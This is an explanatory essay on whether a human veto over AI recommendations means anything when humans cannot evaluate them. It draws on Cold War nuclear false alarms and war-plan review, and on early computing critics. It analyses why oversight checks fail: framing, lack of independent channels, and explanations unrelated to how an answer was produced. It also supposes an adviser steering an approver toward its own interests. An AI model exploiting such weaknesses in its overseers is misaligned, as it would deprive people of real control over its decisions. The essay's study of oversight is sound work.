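# Whether a human veto means anything over recommendations humans cannot evaluate

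## What a final say is and when it can change the outcome

A human veto, or final say, is a person's power to stop an action that someone or something else recommends. Lawmakers and AI developers rely on it as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override, reverse or disregard a system's outputs, and developers design AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to ask users for approval as they work, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes. When the person knows the subject better than the machine, they can catch its mistakes. The safeguard runs into difficulty when the machine is the better judge and the person cannot tell its sound recommendations from its bad ones.

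Suppose an official in an agriculture ministry has until Friday to respond to an outbreak of cattle disease. An AI system has given the official three options: vaccinate in a ring around the infected farms, cull the herds, or ban all movement of cattle in the region. It has also forecast each option's cost and the number of farms infected by the end of the quarter, and it recommends ring vaccination. The system has forecast past outbreaks better than any expert the ministry can call on. The official can approve the recommendation, or refuse it and leave the present measures in place.

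This arrangement already exists in business. *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* (Neely, 2026) describes a wealth management company whose AI agents, by its own account, do the background analysis for client work that lasts up to ten days, such as planning how to fund a tax bill. The agents cannot move money or write to the client. A human adviser reviews the finished plan, adjusts it and carries it out.

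### Preparation and approval

Before the official looks at the screen, the system has gathered evidence, generated options and dropped others, forecast what each would lead to, and ranked them. It has also framed them, which means it has chosen how to describe, order and compare the options and evidence. Framing can sway even people who know the subject well. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did, and largely denied it.

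After all this, the official says yes or no. The veto applies only to that last step. The official can refuse ring vaccination, but refusing it does not bring back a fourth option that the system discarded on Tuesday. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives everyday examples, including a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Both approve the final decision without having decided which candidates or suppliers deserved attention.

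The usual name for the official's position is "human in the loop". Some writers also use the phrase for people who label data or give feedback, but here it means that an action cannot proceed until a person approves it. This arrangement is one of the five levels of autonomy for medical software that Liu and Liu (2026) describe in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. At this level, which they call human-confirmed execution, the software prepares an order that is ready to run, and a clinician must give explicit, informed, case-specific authorization before it is released. One level up, the software acts within set bounds and nobody authorizes the individual case. Long tasks push towards that higher level because, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long period is impossible by construction.

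The hardest part of Liu and Liu's definition to satisfy is "informed". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to make a relevant difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. A stop button that does nothing provides only what they call a pseudo-option. A working veto provides the power but not the knowledge, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the person holding it has both. Divergent Options' *Options for Verifying AI-Drafted Defense Acquisition Documents* (2026) points out that when AI tools draft defence paperwork, a signature alone may not reveal which checks the signer performed.

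Evaluating a recommendation means using something other than the adviser's word to judge whether it is good. An official who approves a recommendation because the system's explanation seems persuasive, but has nothing to compare that explanation with, has not evaluated the recommendation.

### Why a person may be unable to evaluate

A person can check a system's work even when the system is better at the task. In July 2026, a three-dimensional counterexample that the AI system Claude Fable had helped find refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. Mathematicians had failed to find such a map for decades, but confirming one took only a calculation. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof checker on the day it was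 announced.

The official with the cattle outbreak may be unable to do such a calculation because they lack the time, access to the data, or the skill, or because there is no method a human could use. More staff or a later deadline reliably fixes only the lack of time.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They knew how to grade, and could have done the job properly with a free afternoon or four colleagues. Extra time and staff cost money, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling while scarce expertise drives up the cost of verifying the result, so some checks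 become unaffordable even though they are technically possible. A competent reviewer who has time to check only some cases can still reduce harm. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulated markets where AI agents recommend purchases, and let buyers ignore the agent in some share of cases and pick the best product themselves. Doing so in 10% of cases cut the harm from exploitation by 9%, in 20% of cases by 20%, and in half of cases by 59%.

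Extra hours do little for an official who cannot see the farm records behind the forecast. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, put the availability of information first among their preconditions for monitoring a system, ahead of the ability to notice and interpret it. Sometimes the obstacle is deliberate: *How the machine thinks* counts corporate and state secrecy as one form of opacity. The cure is disclosure, or an independent channel, meaning a source of information that the adviser neither produces nor filters. More staff help if the ministry can send them out to count sick cattle. (A leader who must judge a missile warning within minutes, from sensors nobody in the room can inspect, lacks time and access together.)

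The official may have the records and a month to study them, and still lack the skill to see how an epidemic model goes wrong. More generalists will not help, though one epidemiologist might. How much skill a check demands depends on the task. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which concerns university mathematics, separates results that come with a bounded check from results that do not. With a bounded check, a student can confirm a result they could never have produced; without one, verification ["collapses back into full competence"]. The paper adds that the tasks for which AI is most useful, including research-level argument, are exactly those without a bounded check. That goes too far, because the Jacobian counterexample was research-level work with a short check, but the claim is more plausible for policy advice.

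In the hardest case, no available expert could judge the recommendation, even with full access and unlimited time. The philosopher Paul Humphreys describes a related problem, essential epistemic opacity, in which a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know every element that matters to a process. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) applies this notion to neural networks, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses that it is stronger than ordinary ignorance, which study might repair. But a person can sometimes evaluate a recommendation without understanding the process that produced it. Checking Claude Fable's polynomial map, for example, did not require understanding how the model works inside. The official has no method of evaluation only if the process is opaque and the result cannot be tested separately. Forecasts for rival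 policies come close to this, because the ministry will carry out one option and never learn what the other two would have done.

An official who cannot evaluate the recommendations has only the system's track record to go on. That record can justify trusting or distrusting the system in general, but it does not help the official identify which recommendations to refuse. The veto's effect on outcomes depends on identifying them.

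### A model with 1,000 recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 990 are good and 10 are harmful. Accepting a good one gains 1, accepting a harmful one loses 50, and refusing either kind brings 0. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful recommendations they refuse, and their false-refusal rate is the share of good ones they refuse.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-refusal rate | Total |
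|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 490 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Has some discernment | 30% | 5% | 590.5 |
| Refuses at random | 5% | 5% | 465.5 |
| Refuses the wrong ones | 1% | 5% | 445.5 |

The reviewer with some discernment lets through 940.5 good recommendations on average and 7 harmful ones, for a total of 940.5 − 350 = 590.5, which is clearly better than approving everything. Yet of this reviewer's roughly 52 refusals, only 3 stop something harmful and the rest reject something good, so a manager who counted mistaken refusals would conclude that the reviewer was useless.

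On average, the random reviewer stops half a harmful recommendation and loses 49.5 good ones. The last reviewer in the table does even worse, because the harmful recommendations look better than the good ones. This can happen when the adviser knows more than the reviewer. Sound advice may then look strange and a bad plan familiar, so a reviewer who refuses whatever looks strange will refuse the sound advice and accept the bad plan.

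For a catch rate $c$ and a false-refusal rate $f$, the total is

$$990(1-f) - 500(1-c) = 490 + 500c - 990f.$$

Now suppose the refusals have nothing to do with quality. Then $c$ and $f$ equal the same number $r$, and the total becomes $490(1-r)$, which is highest when the reviewer refuses nothing. In general, refusals unrelated to quality cannot beat the better of two policies, approving everything or refusing everything. If approving everything gives a total of $A$, refusing a fraction $r$ at random gives $(1-r)A$. When $A$ is positive, the best $r$ is zero. When $A$ is negative, the best policy is to refuse everything, for a total of zero. For example, if each harmful recommendation subtracted 100 from the total, approving everything would give −10, refusing 5% at random would give −9.5, and refusing everything would give zero.

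Economists and computer scientists have built the same condition into more general models. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, vary the share of good projects, the gains, the losses and each reviewer's error rates. They find that enough fallible reviewers, arranged correctly, can screen projects perfectly if their decisions are not "purely random (or worse)". Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare human-AI teams with the better of two baselines, always following the AI or always following the human. They use the term "discrimination loss" for what a team loses by failing to distinguish cases where the AI is the better judge from cases where the human is.

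A reviewer must have some ability to tell harmful recommendations from good ones, but that may not be enough. With the original numbers, the veto beats approving everything only if $500c$ exceeds $990f$, so the catch rate must be almost twice the false-refusal rate. A reviewer who refuses 8% of the harmful recommendations and 5% of the good ones can tell them apart to some degree, but still lowers the total to 480.5. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and this reviewer would not meet that standard.

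Catch rates alone therefore mean little, since refusing everything gives a perfect one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests of people who check AI work: scoring only the errors they find rewards suspicion. It borrows the remedy from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, also apply to oversight. The theory combines both rates in a measure of sensitivity,

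$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(c) - \Phi^{-1}(f),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The discerning reviewer scores about 1.1, the random one 0, and the one who refuses the wrong recommendations about −0.7. Strictness is a separate matter. With the same sensitivity, a stricter reviewer who refused 48% of the harmful recommendations and 12% of the good ones would bring the total to about 611. No degree of strictness helps a reviewer whose sensitivity is zero.

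As the adviser improves, a reviewer must be more discerning to add value. If harmful recommendations fall from 10 in 1,000 to 2, approving everything yields 898. The reviewer who catches 30% of harmful recommendations and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones yields 878.1, and so now worsens the outcome despite being no worse at the job. In practice the reviewer may well get worse too, because human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out. Higher stakes make the veto more valuable. If the two remaining harmful recommendations each subtract 500, blanket approval yields −2 and the same reviewer yields 248.1. The case for a veto over a very capable system therefore depends mainly on rare, very harmful errors and on whether a human can recognise any of them.

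There is some evidence that people can sometimes tell when a recommendation is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff followed the tool's recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This shows some discernment, but whether it was enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. However, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who decide after seeing an AI's advice do not distinguish correct from incorrect advice well enough to get the full benefit of combining their judgment with the AI's.

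The model leaves out the possibility that a reviewer's presence may change what the adviser proposes, which could matter. Even this effect depends on the reviewer's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, since random refusals give nobody a reason to propose better things. A veto therefore needs either a reviewer with some of that ability or a value that does not lie in outcomes, and five views of the veto differ over which of these is available. Some people think that whoever prepares the choice makes it, because framing leaves the approver little ability to judge. Defenders of the veto as a brake answer that a person can refuse usefully without understanding the recommendation. Others value the veto because someone must answer for the decision, whatever its outcome. Advocates of deference doubt that the human can tell good recommendations from bad at all, and would follow the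 better judge. Researchers on scalable oversight, the search for methods by which weaker judges can supervise more capable systems, want to use AI assistance to help the human judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tries this for fact-checking.

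## How nuclear leaders depend on warning and targeting data

An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. During the Cold War, that decision would have depended on other people's warning that Soviet missiles were on their way, and on a war plan they had prepared that set out the possible responses and the targets each would hit. The president could refuse to launch, but had only minutes to decide and no way to check the warning or the plan personally.

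### From the sensor to the president

Warning data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Senators Hart and Goldwater traced its path in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Because the two methods rely on different physical effects, something that caused a false reading in one was unlikely to cause a matching one in the other. The table combines the senators' account with warning times from *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents published by the National Security Archive.

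| Sensor | What it detected | Warning before impact | How the data reached other command posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Missiles of any kind, shortly after launch | 25 to 30 minutes for land-based missiles | Directly, and through NORAD |
| PAVE PAWS radars | Submarine-launched missiles, within minutes of launch | A few minutes | Directly, and through NORAD |
| BMEWS radars | Land-based missiles, several minutes after launch | About 15 minutes | Only through NORAD |
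| PARCS radar | Land-based missiles near the end of their flight | The last minutes | Only through NORAD |

Three other command posts received these data: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its backup in Maryland. For a submarine-launched attack, officers at these posts could compare NORAD's computed picture with a separate one that came straight from the sensors.

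When a reading looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president joined only if the next step, a missile attack conference, was called. From January 1979 to June 1980 the officers held 147 display conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, on top of 3,703 routine ones. Four cases went on to a threat assessment conference, including one involving real missiles that Soviet troops had fired in training. Nobody ever called a missile attack conference. Duty officers and generals therefore rejected the false warnings, and a president would have seen only what they passed on.

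A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one could take much less. Robert Gates, a National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes of that time to decide. This limit came from the option of launching before Soviet missiles destroyed American weapons and command posts.

William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), he called for forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of the country's choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

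### The false alarms

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center connected Odom to a threat assessment conference. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defence secretary, but did not because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom told Brzezinski afterwards, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that he could have put the president on the line instantly. But the president would have had "only the uncertain data", which was too little for anyone to decide with confidence.

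Five weeks later, on 9 November, software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test reached NORAD's live warning display and screens at SAC and the Pentagon. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a memo from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explaining the episode to Carter. By Brown's account, NORAD's staff could not at first tell that the attack was false, and they correctly began alert procedures. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies, because they received some sensor data directly. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected nothing either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. Brown wrote that the threat assessment conference had settled the matter in less than six minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the airborne command post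 from which a president would run a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

A later posting by the National Security Archive is harder to reconcile with this account. According to the posting, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching. But NORAD briefers had told Senator Hart in December 1979 that almost from the outset they saw "a very high probability" of a false warning. Perhaps people at NORAD held different views, or someone revised the story afterwards. Brown ended his memo with points to stress to Congress, the media and allies, which is a reason to be cautious about his timings. If NORAD did believe in the attack at eight minutes, officers elsewhere who were looking at the sensors' own data had spotted the error well before the command responsible for interpreting that data.

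The alarms of 1980 had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages to show that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. According to the Pentagon, a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

A small version of the fault appeared on 28 May. In a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, Budura (1980) records that SAC and the Maryland backup displayed different numbers of missiles at different times, while the screens at NORAD and the Pentagon stayed clear. NORAD's operations staff began an analysis.

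Six days later, at 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the sensors connected directly to SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon had not detected any hostile missiles. Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were false. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

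To find the fault, NORAD's engineers ran their computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, and they reproduced the fault on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC and the Pentagon again received reports of missiles that appeared only in NORAD's data, and SAC's crews again started their engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time officers dealt with the warning without a threat assessment conference, and that the president's airborne command post did not move.

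Hart and Goldwater list three signs that the 3 June alarm was false: the sensors reported no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers. On 9 November, only the comparison with the sensors helped much at first, because the test software had been written to look like an attack and every post received the same picture. Random errors are easier to catch than plausible ones, so an officer who had seen only NORAD's display could have rejected the June alarms because of their odd numbers, but would have had far less reason to doubt the November one.

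### The story of Brzezinski's 3 a.m. call

The best-known account of the November alarm comes from the memoirs of Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before he called the president, and told Odom to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. Gates blames exercise tapes loaded by mistake, which suggests that the calls took place on 9 November.

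Gates describes a call at night, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The alarm of 3 June 1980 came in the middle of the night in Washington, and Odom monitored that conference call, which he described as "eerie". The faulty chip also produced figures such as 200 and 2,000, which resemble Gates's 2,200 more than the 1,400 on the November screens does. Part of the story may also come from the October alarm, when the telephone woke Odom himself, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Brzezinski may well have received a call like the one Gates describes, but the date is doubtful, and the story probably mixes details from more than one night.

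The false alarm that reached Brzezinski is instructive even if it happened in June. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he had no information showing that the warning was false. He could ask for confirmation, and the answer came from people who could check other sensors.

In November, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter about reports that nobody had told him or the defence secretary of the alarm. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Whatever its motive, the complaint rested on the assumption that involving the president would have made the situation safer. Odom's October remark about "only the uncertain data" suggests that the president's involvement would have added very little, and a hurried president might have made things worse.

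### Brown's "human safeguards" and Sagan's criticism

Brown found the November alarm reassuring overall. He told Carter that the warning system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". After the June alarms he was less comfortable, calling the situation "very serious" and warning that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. But he relied on "human safeguards", the people who read the data, and Time quotes his assurance that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They thought that the people in the system had correctly evaluated the electronic errors and that the country had not been close to nuclear war.

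Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disputed this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during the same false alarms, or if relations had been in crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Sagan also thought the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the command system's design. Officials blamed a cheap chip or someone with the wrong tape, and so persuaded themselves that the system was sound.

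A good deal of evidence supports the point about design. Before November 1979, NORAD's staff had asked for a separate test computer and been refused for lack of money. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of work had failed to reproduce the November fault. He could not say whether a person or a computer had caused it, but wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. Three more false alarms, from another cause, followed within three months. Until then NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending, so its officers could not see the false missiles that SAC saw. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the GAO, Congress's auditor, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. The chip remained only the most likely cause of the later alarms. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make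 it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

Sagan's claim that a crisis might have changed the outcome is harder to test, but it is plausible. In a calm period a massive surprise attack is very unlikely, so officers have reason to doubt the first report of one. In a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 the same report would be much more credible. A later GAO testimony to Congress, from 1985, was also less relaxed than the senators had been: American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". (Even precautions carry some risk. Journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might read an American alert as preparation for an attack, and a US official could only hope that their safeguards were as good.)

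The officers' record also proves less than Brown suggested. They rejected every false warning before anyone did anything irreversible, but someone who disbelieved every warning would have had the same record, because no real attack ever came. Hart and Goldwater recognized this problem and asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first, which nobody could know. But the officers had a good reason to disbelieve the warnings, because sensors that should have detected any missiles had detected nothing.

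The most useful repairs made it easier and more routine to compare NORAD's data with the data that came directly from the sensors. NORAD's engineers gave the line-test messages a format that nobody could mistake for an attack, and installed a display of what NORAD was transmitting. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. After June, under most conditions, the officer had to compare the two sets of data first. The human safeguard that Brown praised therefore consisted largely of an independent channel, which SAC's standing orders in June did not yet require anyone to consult before starting the bombers' engines.

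### How presidential guidance became a list of targets

If a warning was genuine, the president would turn to the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the secret plan for nuclear war. Presidents gave broad guidance on the kinds of target to threaten and the choices they wanted. The defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs expanded this into detailed instructions. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, at Strategic Air Command's headquarters near Omaha, then picked individual targets, decided how many weapons each required, and grouped the strikes into options. Very few civilians examined the results.

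Carter took more interest than most presidents. He had studied physics and served on submarines, and on 6 October 1977 he became the first president to take part in a simulated missile attack conference, an exercise code-named Ivory Item. The National Security Archive (2024) has published the surviving records. The scenario was a surprise attack by Soviet land-based missiles. The briefing material for these exercises offered three responses, at least two of which were "Major Attack Options" that probably involved hundreds of warheads or more. One was a smaller version meant to limit deaths and spare the Soviet government so that the United States could negotiate with it. Another carried out the full option. A computer program estimated the deaths from blast, radiation and six months of fallout. After a practice run earlier that year, staff had doubted whether the officer presenting the options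 could answer questions about their consequences. Whether Carter ordered a launch in the exercise remains secret.

More than 20 people were on the line during the exercise, and Carter did not know most of them. His deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, remembered Carter asking how he could take advice from people without knowing who they were. Carter also found the "Decision Handbook", the guide to the options that travels with the president, too complicated. Its designers had spent years guessing what a president would want to see, "without a single clue from the President", according to a National Security Council document. After the exercise, they simplified the presentation and cut the number of participants. According to the same document, these were the first changes to the SIOP ever to come from this kind of presidential guidance.

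As far as the surviving documents show, Carter did not question the targets or the high levels of destruction that the plan demanded. He had improved how the options were presented but left their content much as the planners had made it. Carter had rare technical knowledge and an unusual interest in the subject, and he was taking part in an exercise rather than responding to a real attack. A less interested president with five minutes to decide would have had even less influence on what the options contained. In his June 1980 memo, Odom compared the plan with the German and Russian war plans of 1914. He wrote that nobody could reverse it once it had begun, that the planners had only a vague notion of its consequences, and that it served nobody's war aims.

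In 1991 the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*, reported on a two-year secret review of targets by a small team of senior Pentagon civilians. Franklin Miller, a central figure in Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb* (2020), led the review. The U.S. nuclear war plan contained about 8,500 targets and some 12,000 weapons. The reviewers cut well over 1,000 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000. Some had been dubious from the start, such as unmanned alternative command posts and reserve airstrips. The reviewers also changed rules that assigned four or more weapons to a single important target, and lowered some of the required probabilities of destruction.

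These excesses arose because planners had for decades expanded the list of targets to keep pace with the production of warheads. A former senior military official told the newspaper that the strategic forces had "grown almost mindlessly" in competition with the Soviet Union. A president could not have discovered this from the handbook, which presented options but not the reasons for each target.

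General Lee Butler, who had pushed for reform in an earlier job and became head of SAC in 1991, promised Congress that he would review the next plan himself, target by target and weapon by weapon. He called this his "sanity check" on why the plan struck each target and how many weapons it assigned.

Civilian scrutiny accounts for only some of the cuts. About 1,000 of the deleted targets were in Eastern Europe and were dropped mainly because the Warsaw Pact had collapsed. Budget cuts and an expected arms treaty added to the pressure for reductions. Military leaders had themselves asked for the review, and Butler was a general. But the dubious airstrips and surplus warheads were errors that had stayed in the plan through several presidencies, until people from outside the planning staff could read the list, had two years to ask questions, and had the backing of the defence secretary, Dick Cheney.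 The task was within human understanding, but presidents and nearly all their advisers had lacked the time and access to do it.

### Warning and options prepared by AI

Military commanders now want AI to help with both kinds of preparation. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which inherited SAC's nuclear role, argued that AI would help leaders understand large amounts of data and decide faster. He added that it must never make those decisions. A few weeks later, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers the final order, but not who or what interprets the radar returns or writes the options.

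Suppose an AI system merges satellite, radar and other intelligence into one assessment and sends it to every command post. If officers keep the direct feeds, they can still make the comparison that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. They lose that check if a later budget removes the feeds because the merged picture is usually better. They would probably also lose the cues that helped in June 1980, when a random hardware fault produced numbers that made no sense and differed from post to post. A mistaken assessment from a capable system would be orderly, come with reasons and be the same everywhere, and in that respect it would resemble the test software of November 1979.

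Faster analysis could give people more time for checking, but it could also encourage planners to rely on even shorter deadlines, which would cancel the benefit. Miller's team needed two years to examine the war plan's target list, which changed slowly and existed on paper. If an AI system composed new options during a crisis, nobody could review them beforehand. Reviewers could examine the system and its instructions and test it on invented crises, but that is a weaker check than reading the targets.

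So far the old lessons apply. Leaders need direct access to the sensors, more time, and outsiders who are allowed to read the plan. But those lessons come from systems that were no better at judging than the people who used them. NORAD's computers collected, counted and transmitted data. The officers knew what a missile attack should look like, so when the display showed 200 missiles and the radars showed none, they knew to believe the radars. The reviewers in 1991 likewise knew enough to see that an unmanned command post might not be worth targeting with a warhead.

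An AI system might find signs of an attack in data where no human can see any. It might, for example, combine submarine movements, radio traffic and satellite images, and warn that an attack will begin within the hour. In 1979, checking the direct feeds and finding no missiles would have exposed a false alarm. Here an officer would find no missiles even if the warning was right, because nobody would have launched anything yet. The officer could still reject the warning because something seems odd, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did with a satellite warning in 1983, but a correct warning from a system that notices more than people do may also seem odd. Access to evidence through an independent channel does not give people the skill to interpret it when only the system understands it.

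The system's track record would also be of limited help. Engineers could count its false alarms in peacetime, but they would have to rely on missile tests and simulations to estimate how often it would recognise a real nuclear attack on the United States, because there has never been one.

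## The view that whoever prepares the choice makes it

Some critics think the human veto is meaningless because whoever gathers the evidence and writes the options has already made the decision, and the person who approves it only signs it. They think this happens whenever the approver cannot evaluate the recommendation and the adviser's aims differ somewhat from the approver's, even if the adviser is honest and the approver is diligent. Two computer pioneers made this case about the machines of their day, and economists later modeled the same situation without having computers in mind.

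### Early warnings about machines that people cannot follow

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the view that a machine built by humans must always remain open to human correction. He pointed to checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. Wiener accepted that people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they built. But a fast machine may finish its task long before then, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

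A working off switch does not solve this problem. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the body sends no signals about its position. In another example, the owner of an automated bottle factory can halt production at any time but goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have. Wiener also imagined a clever Greek slave who belonged to a less intelligent Roman. The Roman could refuse any suggestion, but the slave must often have steered his decisions anyway.

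A rule that made the machine wait would help when the problem is speed, and the factory owner mainly needed sales figures. The Roman is harder to help because, even with all day to think and every document in the house, he may still have been unable to tell when the slave's advice served the slave's own interests.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that Wiener's prediction had come true within about ten years. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he had in mind the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and ran war games in the Pentagon. Teams of programmers had patched them together over years, and most had left by the time anyone relied on the results. Nobody could state the rules that produced a given answer. He contrasted these systems with Mathlab, an applied mathematics program built on a mathematical theory that users could dispute if they doubted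 its answers. Officials who doubted a list of targets had no such theory to dispute. He wrote that policy makers had handed over their decisions while keeping the illusion that they were asking and answering the questions. He thought control over the questions mattered most, because "whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers."

His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) gives the example of the secret US bombing of Cambodia, during which the Pentagon's computers turned genuine reports of the strikes into false ones. By Weizenbaum's account, senior officials with access to these secret reports believed them because they came from the computer. But people had ordered the falsification, so the case is weak evidence about machines that nobody understands. It better illustrates how officials can be deceived when they have only one source of information, since a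 conversation with a bomber crew could have exposed the lie.

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied on behalf of the field in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought that programs were dangerous mainly in the hands of poor managers. In his view, a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. Programmers can help by writing programs that display their line of reasoning and let users query the programs' assumptions.

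This was a good answer for programs that applied rules a person had written down, but it is less convincing for systems that search or learn. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture on Weizenbaum, uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, to illustrate that someone may know how a program works without knowing why it made a particular move. Language models do give reasons when a user asks for them. But *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) points out that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, and that the explanation may have little to do with what produced the answer. A manager who reads the explanation may still not know the basis for the decision.

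Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless researchers learn to control its aims, made the most sweeping version of the claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He considered whether humans could safely use an AI's plan for protecting the world from other, dangerous AIs by checking the plan first. He argued that such a plan would be valuable because the AI had worked out something about the world that people did not know, and that without this knowledge people could not trace all the plan's effects. He concluded that no plan is both powerful enough for this purpose and checkable by humans.

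That argument is convincing for a plan that must work the first time and that affects economies and governments, but it is too strong as a rule about all powerful outputs. The Jacobian counterexample, for instance, was easy to confirm. Regulators approve drugs whose effects on patients they can't predict from the molecule, because they can learn those effects from trials on small groups. The agriculture official could likewise try ring vaccination in one district, if the disease spreads slowly enough. The argument's strength therefore depends largely on whether people can divide a plan into steps they can test and reverse.

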